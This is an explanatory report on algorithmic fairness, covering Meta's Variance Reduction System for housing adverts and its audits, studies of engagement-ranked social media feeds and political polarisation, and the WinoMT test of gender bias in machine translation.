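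Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to separate this effect from advertisers' own choices. They ran pairs of adverts with the same targeting and found that Meta's delivery was skewed by gender and race. Imana and colleagues build on this method.

### The target in the 2022 settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in adverts for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law. The government objected to tools that let advertisers select audiences by traits such as race. It also alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms showed housing adverts to groups whose mix of sexes and races differed from that of the people advertisers had targeted.

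The two sides settled the same month. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing adverts. It later voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the gap between the groups who could have seen an advert and the groups who did:

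$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g \left| \text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g \right|$$

The delivered share is group $g$'s share of the advert's impressions, which are the times Meta displayed it. If women and men are each 50% of the eligible audience, but women receive 60% of the impressions and men 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the fraction of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap. For race, the sum runs over four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

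The eligible share weights each person in the targeted audience by the number of adverts of any kind that Meta showed them in the last 30 days, so someone who rarely opens Facebook hardly affects the target. If an audience has equal numbers of women and men but the women saw 60% of those adverts, the eligible share for women is 60%.

The target resembles LinkedIn's 2019 rule of proportional representation. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and their fellow Meta engineers (2023) say that Meta's target amounts to equal opportunity if everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified to see the advert. If targeting is only a rough guide to who might be interested, it is closer to demographic parity. They chose the advertiser's audience as the baseline because Meta's ranking algorithms don't influence it, and because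 Meta already restricts how advertisers can target adverts for housing, jobs and credit.

The settlement sets *coverage* targets, meaning the share of housing adverts that must stay under a given variance, so it does not require low variance for every advert. The table shows these targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, alongside the results Meta reported for two periods in 2024.

| Variance | Target coverage | January–April | May–August |
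|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved, recalculated these figures and got the same results. It also tested parts of the calculation with artificial data, according to its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It did find problems. In the earlier period, for example, Meta had left out some housing adverts that were also labelled as job or credit adverts, though it still met the targets once Guidehouse included them.

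However, Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. Its agreement with Meta is therefore strong evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right.

### How the system changes who sees an advert

VRS multiplies the bid. In the landlord's auction, a multiplier of 1.5 for the woman would raise the advert's value from 5 cents to 7, enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.6 for the man would cut its value from 7 cents to 4.6, and he would no longer see it. Advertisers receive no information about these adjustments.

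A machine-learning model determines when to adjust a bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user's activity and a record of which groups the advert has under-served so far. Meta does not give it the user's gender or race, so it has to learn which kinds of user tend to reduce this shortfall when they are shown the advert. One part of the model handles gender and another handles race, and the system raises the bid only if both parts select an increase.

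To measure the gap, Meta still needs to know how many impressions went to each group. It takes gender from users' profiles. For race, it uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and postcodes:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, postcode}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{postcode} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain postcode. For someone with that surname in that postcode, the odds of being Black rather than white are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or a two in three chance. Meta counts the person as Black because that chance is above its 50% threshold. It then adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy.

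The estimates can be wrong for many individuals. Guidehouse found in its artificial data that changing the threshold altered the variance and coverage, though it accepted 50% as standard practice. Imana and colleagues add that errors in the estimates can hide part of a real gap. The noise also makes outside checks harder, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of VRS on live adverts for two weeks. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10%.

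| Version | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

A 54% reduction would take that share from, say, 40% of adverts to about 18%. Both versions helped, and being able to lower bids helped a lot. But lowering a bid narrows the gap by making one group less likely to see the advert, and does not guarantee that anyone in the other group will see it instead.

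### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they bought adverts. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which should turn VRS on, and once without the label. Meta might have rejected real housing adverts that lacked the label, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected delivery of most of these adverts to be skewed without VRS. The hair product, for instance, is stereotypically associated with Black women, and golf with white men.

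Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 people from each combination of two races and two genders. Meta tells advertisers the gender and location of the people who saw an advert, but not their race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others to infer race from location. Six adverts, two traits and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

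Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

But VRS also reduced the average *reach*, the number of different people who saw an advert, by 9.82%, and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are almost the same finding, because the adverts in each pair had the same budget, so reaching fewer people meant spending more on each.

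Imana and colleagues then used the six pairs for the hair product to see which groups lost viewers. In four pairs, fewer people in each group (Black and white users, or women and men) saw the advert with VRS than without it. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. After publication, the researchers corrected a mistake in the figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.

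VRS had much less effect on adverts labelled as employment or credit than on those labelled as housing. The researchers estimated that 42% of the hair product's impressions should have gone to Black users. With the housing label, the actual share was 43–44%. With an employment or credit label, it was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without VRS, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta is not legally bound to any target for employment or credit adverts and may apply a looser one. The comparison shows that the protection can be weak, but it used only one product with three repetitions per label, so it doesn't establish how weak the protection usually is.

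The most serious doubt about these results concerns the baseline. Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of all their adverts with VRS. Measured against that average, the adverts would look close to the target even if VRS were pulling them all towards the wrong one. The researchers did find some independent support for their estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters than the Black voters on their lists to accounts, and more of the women than the men, so the audiences it could reach were about 43% Black and 45% male, very close to the estimated eligible shares of 42% and 45%.

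The findings on reach are less certain than those on race variance. To stop the two adverts in a pair from bidding against each other, the researchers targeted them at different random audiences, so the adverts may have faced different competition from other advertisers. These chance differences should largely cancel out over 36 pairs, but they could matter more in the six hair-product pairs, which provide the breakdown by group. The researchers also assumed that the housing label's only effect was to turn on VRS. A $20 campaign is weak evidence of how Meta treats a large one.

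### What the target leaves out

Imana and colleagues also criticise the target itself, which has three gaps that would remain even if Meta's system worked perfectly.

The first weakness of the variance measure is that it counts impressions, not people. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an advert for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each gender receives half of the impressions, so the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advert. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert, instead.

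The second gap is that Meta can choose which adverts miss the target. Coverage gives an advert with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took about 33,000 political adverts from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The coverage target for race lets 19% of adverts exceed a variance of 10%. A random 19% of the sample would account for about 19% of impressions, but the 19% with the most impressions would account for 78.9%. Under the stricter 5% threshold, the largest 39% would account for 90.3%.

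There is no evidence that Meta exempts large campaigns, and the calculation assumes that housing adverts vary in size as much as political ones. Still, the settlement could have addressed this risk simply by setting separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

The third gap is that the target permits *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience for an advert for a home, and Meta shows it 400 times to men and 600 times to women. The variance is 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by showing the advert 200 more times to men or 200 fewer times to women. Both changes meet the target equally well, but only the first tells more people about the home. A rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent the worst cases.

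Levelling down is sometimes less pointless than it looks here. If an advertiser's budget is fixed and men are more expensive to reach, including them may mean reaching fewer people in total. The objection to levelling down is strongest when both groups lose viewers, as in four of the hair-product pairs.

Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS does not account for traits such as disability and national origin, or for combinations of traits. An audience might have equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women who all use Facebook equally often. If half of an advert's impressions went to white men and half to Black women, the variance would be zero for both gender and race, but no white woman or Black man would see the advert. Rampisela's tests of recommenders showed the same risk.

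### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested a common reply to critics of a fairness measure, that any alternative would cost more. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS, again with 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more people than VRS, and so cost less per person, in the vast majority of comparisons for each group examined (Black users, white users, women and men). This is probably because Meta's software could still look for the people who were cheapest to reach within each small campaign, while VRS has to outbid rivals for particular users.

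Advertisers can also understand a split budget more easily than a hidden multiplier. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because one group may cost more to reach than another. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they target, and Meta's rules restrict the use of such traits in housing adverts. Each extra trait also multiplies the number of campaigns. Imana and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, using the same estimates of race as VRS. They do not present this as a finished solution, but their result shows that at least part of the loss of reach under VRS came from Meta's design rather than from balancing delivery itself.

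### The end of the settlement, and decisions in Europe

When Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the coverage targets in January 2023, the department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and neither side appears to have said publicly whether Meta still runs VRS or what standard it now applies. The agreement did not require Meta to keep meeting the targets after its term ended.

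On 18 February 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Facebook had mainly shown "typically female professions" to women. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute classed Meta's conduct as indirect discrimination, which generally means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without explicitly singling it out.

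France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta told reporters that it disagreed with the decision and was "assessing" its options, according to NDTV.

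The European bodies judged whether delivery was discriminatory, whereas the American settlement specified how much skew to allow. A general duty not to discriminate is harder to satisfy with a technicality such as showing one woman the same advert 100 times. But anyone checking whether Meta has complied still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and whether to count impressions or people.

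## Do social media feeds serve what people value, or what they click?

Platforms also use predictions of what people will click to decide which posts to show them between adverts. No settlement sets a target for ranking these posts, and platforms mostly favour those that people are likely to engage with. This serves users well only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they value. When researchers asked Twitter users about individual tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological one overall, but liked its political tweets less. It is less clear whether feeds also change political opinions, because experiments on Facebook and X have produced different results.

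### Why engagement became the default

"Engagement is easy to measure," Ziv Epstein, who has studied X's feed, says in a press release that *Don't Feed It* quotes. An app records every click and pause without asking users anything, whereas surveys interrupt people and few respond.

There is also a theoretical case for engagement. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, inferred from people's choices, from *stated preferences*, what people say they want when asked. They have usually trusted choices more, because people don't always do what they say and may give answers that make them look good.

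X's ranking formula combines many kinds of predicted engagement into one weighted score. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The code the company published that year weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*. With that weight, a 1% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like.

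Companies test new versions of a ranking on random groups of users and tend to keep the versions that bring people back. The predicted chance that a user will reply to a post is therefore a proxy for retention, and retention is a proxy for whether people value the service. Either proxy can be wrong, since people also reply in anger and return out of habit.

Platforms do use some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. The experts agreed that this can improve retention. But answers are much rarer than clicks, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

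### Values engineering

When ranking for engagement produces results that a company does not want, its engineers usually patch the ranking. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call this practice *values engineering* and divide it into three steps. First, the company identifies a concept, such as clickbait. Next, it finds a way to measure the concept, typically by paying people to label examples and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, it adjusts the recommender, which it can do by adding the classifier's output to the training objective, removing or demoting individual posts, or approving only software changes that reduce clickbait.

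Facebook's work on clickbait shows why companies turned to classifiers. Ranking by predicted clicks had rewarded sensational headlines on poor articles. Facebook first looked for simple signs of disappointment, such as people returning quickly from an article or clicking without sharing. This approach missed a lot of clickbait, so the company trained a classifier on examples people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues report that recommenders with such classifiers work better than those that rely only on hand-designed signals.

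Twitter tried to promote "healthy conversation" rather than suppress bad content. One version of the idea had four parts: shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity. Twitter built a prototype from models trained on human labels and also tested a classifier for "toxic" comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Stray and colleagues warn that such classifiers can misread language in ways biased by race and gender, so a company that demotes "toxic" posts could also silence people who have done nothing wrong.

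A classifier can find the right posts without making users better off. Facebook's 2018 score for interactions with friends and family was meant as a proxy for well-being, but when Stray and colleagues were writing, the company had not published anything on whether users' well-being had improved.

They mainly criticize values engineering for being reactive. Companies address one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and each fix can take months or years. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. If a company optimizes for time spent in the app instead of clicks, it may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Engineers also tend to notice problems that affect people like themselves, and users rarely have a say in which values the company pursues.

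### What Twitter users said they wanted

A later study by Milli, Carroll and others asked Twitter users what they valued, which Milli's earlier study of Twitter notifications had not done. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

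The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
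| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows show opposite results for the same algorithm, depending on whether one counts all tweets or only political ones. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the algorithmic feed, but time spent doesn't measure whether they would endorse what they saw.

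Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty they had collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A feed based on stated preferences may therefore show people less from those they disagree with.

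Changing how ties were broken largely avoided this. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had ordered them at random. When they instead put the less hostile tweet first, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might find more civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

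The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one at a time, while someone scrolling might skip most of them.

Giving people what they choose may not even be good for business. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, so the first kind would have scored higher on engagement. But people who got them felt their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

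When a 2026 poll asked Americans about whole feeds, they preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may accustom people to them. Either way, a company that listens mainly to its most active users will hear more support for algorithmic feeds than there is among the public. Many people also never change the default setting, which some legislators now regulate.

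### Which values does X amplify?

Epstein and colleagues asked people about their broader values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The questionnaire covers 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model trained on human labels scored how strongly posts expressed each value. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, using only posts from accounts the person followed.

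The researchers compared the order of a person's values with the order in which the algorithm amplified them, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If someone ranks caring first, tradition second and achievement third, but the algorithm amplifies tradition most, then achievement, then caring, the correlation is −0.5.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15. In general, it favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The results differed by party:

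| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, so Epstein and colleagues suspect that the problem is replies rather than engagement in general. For example, a Democrat who keeps replying to argue with posts about strict obedience gives the algorithm a strong signal to show more of them, which leads to more arguing. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but they could still matter because the algorithm weights them heavily.

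This explanation is plausible but untested. The study was observational, and its data on personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, probably including only about 65 replies. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the gap between the parties could also arise because X has more right-wing content.

The evidence of misalignment is stronger for Democrats than for users overall. In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans. A rank correlation also ignores the size of each effect, so it can be negative even if the algorithm changes the mix of values only a little. The analysis left out posts that X adds to the feed from accounts people don't follow, and X has rebuilt its ranking model since 2024.

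A recommender can learn from behaviour without working against people's values. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026) found a weak positive match between readers' values and the books that standard recommenders suggested to them. But Doting inferred those values from the words in readers' reviews. Reviews are also a kind of behaviour, so the result is not directly comparable with one from a questionnaire.

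### Re-ranking feeds for civility

Researchers can now test other ways of ranking a feed without the platform's permission. A browser extension intercepts the feed before it appears on screen, sends the posts to a server where a language model scores them, and displays them in a new order.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used this method on X to test whether hostile political posts cause *affective polarisation*, or dislike of people in the other party. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight, and about one post in ten did.

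The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, with the first three days as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of participants. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's politics. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation.

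Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. Most participants did not notice the change to their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The extension demoted about 85 posts a day in one experiment and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

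Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. They argue that any effect would be small, but their figures don't quite support this. People liked 4.15% of posts in the calmer feed and 4.96% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the calmer feed reduced the rate of likes by about one-sixth, which platforms would probably not consider small.

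The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger test. Its organisers invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three with the help of a panel of judges, and added two of their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of the five alternatives.

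| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Promoted posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and demoted insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
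| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party, which not everybody would count as progress. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

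The new rankings cut time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can become better for society without necessarily hurting the platform's business. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, most clearly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because news is often unpleasant and both rankings showed posts from accounts people didn't follow. Add News did best on polarisation but was among the worst on user experience, so judging it requires deciding which of the two matters more.

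These effects are small, and the one on polarisation only just reached statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. Stray and colleagues think a platform could achieve larger effects, since the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

The Challenge's organisers and judges chose the values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead lets users set their own weights on Schwartz's values and ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed a lot from engagement-based feeds. This approach respects people's autonomy, but someone could use it to hide every opposing view, as in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

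### Switching the algorithm off, and on

A simpler remedy is to remove the algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which Meta and academics gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed.

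A related experiment cut the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on opinions either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

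The Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who were already used to the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had previously used the algorithmic feed, X's default. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with people who kept the same feed.

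| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The political effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, because Democrats' views barely changed.

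The 4.7-point shift is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7. But sample size is unlikely to explain the difference between the columns. The groups that began on the algorithmic feed had three times as many people, so a reversal of similar size would have been easier to detect there.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, while news organisations wrote 27% and 11% respectively. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts 32% and 33%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, because that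 feed shows whatever the followed accounts publish. When long-standing users of the algorithm switched it off, they kept following the accounts it had led them to, and so kept seeing much of the same material.

On this account, the Meta and X results do not conflict. Meta tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect from doing that. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore cannot show that it never had one. Milli and colleagues' audit used the chronological feed as a neutral baseline, so it may have understated the algorithm's effects if the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed.

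The asymmetry may have other explanations. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated, more interested in news and perhaps keener to control what they saw, so they might have reacted more strongly to an unfamiliar feed. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge they could not rule out differences in personality. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) omits this caveat and states that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry.

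The platforms and dates also differ. X in 2023 had a new owner and a more political audience than Facebook, and an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not shift opinion in one direction. Nobody has published a test of switching Facebook's algorithm on, so we don't know whether it would have the same effect. Researchers could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning feeds to people who have just joined a platform and follow nobody. They could also switch the algorithm off for existing users and, with their consent, unfollow the accounts it had led them to follow.

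Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of opponents may be too stable to change in seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues changed dislike of opponents in one week, but they had removed nearly all the most hostile posts, which switching to a chronological feed does not do.

### Changes in what people post

All of these experiments compare users who see different feeds at the same time, so they miss any effect that reaches everybody. Suppose that politicians learn that attacks spread well in ranked feeds, and the share of attacks in their posts rises from 10% to 20%. An experiment then moves half its volunteers to a chronological feed. Both halves follow the same politicians, so both see more attacks than before. The experiment might find no difference, even though ranking had changed what everyone reads.

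Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have paid too little attention to how feeds affect what people post. People learn which messages the ranking spreads, and what they post gradually changes. Feeds could therefore have a large effect on public debate even if their effects on individual readers are weak.

Some evidence suggests that engagement gives politicians an incentive to post partisan attacks. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, who received far more engagement for attacking the other party than for describing their legislative achievements. This does not show that politicians post more attacks as a result. The incentive may also depend on the kind of post, because Piccardi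 and colleagues found that the most hostile political posts in their study received no more engagement than moderate ones.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that favours constructive posts. But people could also learn to satisfy the classifier, for instance by presenting an attack as a compassionate personal story. To find out how posting would change, a platform would have to introduce the new ranking across a whole country or region at once and compare posts there with posts elsewhere.

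## How is gender fairness measured in machine translation?

A translation system often has to add a fact that the writer left out. The English words "the doctor" do not indicate gender, but Spanish has *el doctor* for a man and *la doctora* for a woman, so a system translating into Spanish normally has to pick one. Researchers study gender fairness in translation mostly by checking how systems make this choice.

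### Errors and guesses

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" refers to the doctor, so *el doctor* is an error in a Spanish translation. The sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so both *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are acceptable.

A single translation can show that a system got the doctor's gender wrong, but it takes many translations to show bias about the nurse, whose gender the source doesn't specify. If a system translates 95 of 100 such nurses as women, the pattern is evidence of bias even though no single sentence is wrong.

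Translators have to guess a person's gender much more often with some languages than with others. Basque and Turkish do not distinguish "he" from "she", so a translator working from them has fewer clues than one working from English. Italian marks gender on many articles, adjectives and participles, so "I am happy" becomes *sono contenta* if the speaker is a woman and *sono contento* if the speaker is a man.

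### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky and colleagues built the first large test of gender bias in translation, WinoMT, from 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor. Nearly all contain a pronoun that reveals one person's gender. Women and men appear about equally often, as do roles that fit and defy stereotypes, which the researchers took from American employment statistics. The test has three steps:

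1. The system translates every sentence.
2. Software matches the English words to the translated ones, to find which Spanish word stands for "doctor".
3. Another program works out the gender of that word from its form or its article.

Native speakers checked a sample and agreed with the software 87% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (90%).

The main score is accuracy, the share of sentences with the right gender. The other two scores compare F1, which combines precision (how many of the feminine translations should be feminine) with recall (how many of the women receive a feminine translation):

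$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The gender gap, $\Delta_G$, is the F1 for men minus the F1 for women. The stereotype gap, $\Delta_S$, is the F1 for stereotypical roles minus the F1 for roles that defy stereotypes. These are some of the 2019 results:

| System and target language | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
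| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate of all and had no gender gap, but they depended heavily on stereotypes. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had the smallest stereotype gap of any commercial system but the largest gender gap.

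*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that a system that translates nearly everyone as male has a stereotype gap close to zero, because it is right about half the time whether or not a role fits the stereotype. On a balanced set of women and men, a system that translated everyone as male would have a gender gap of 67.

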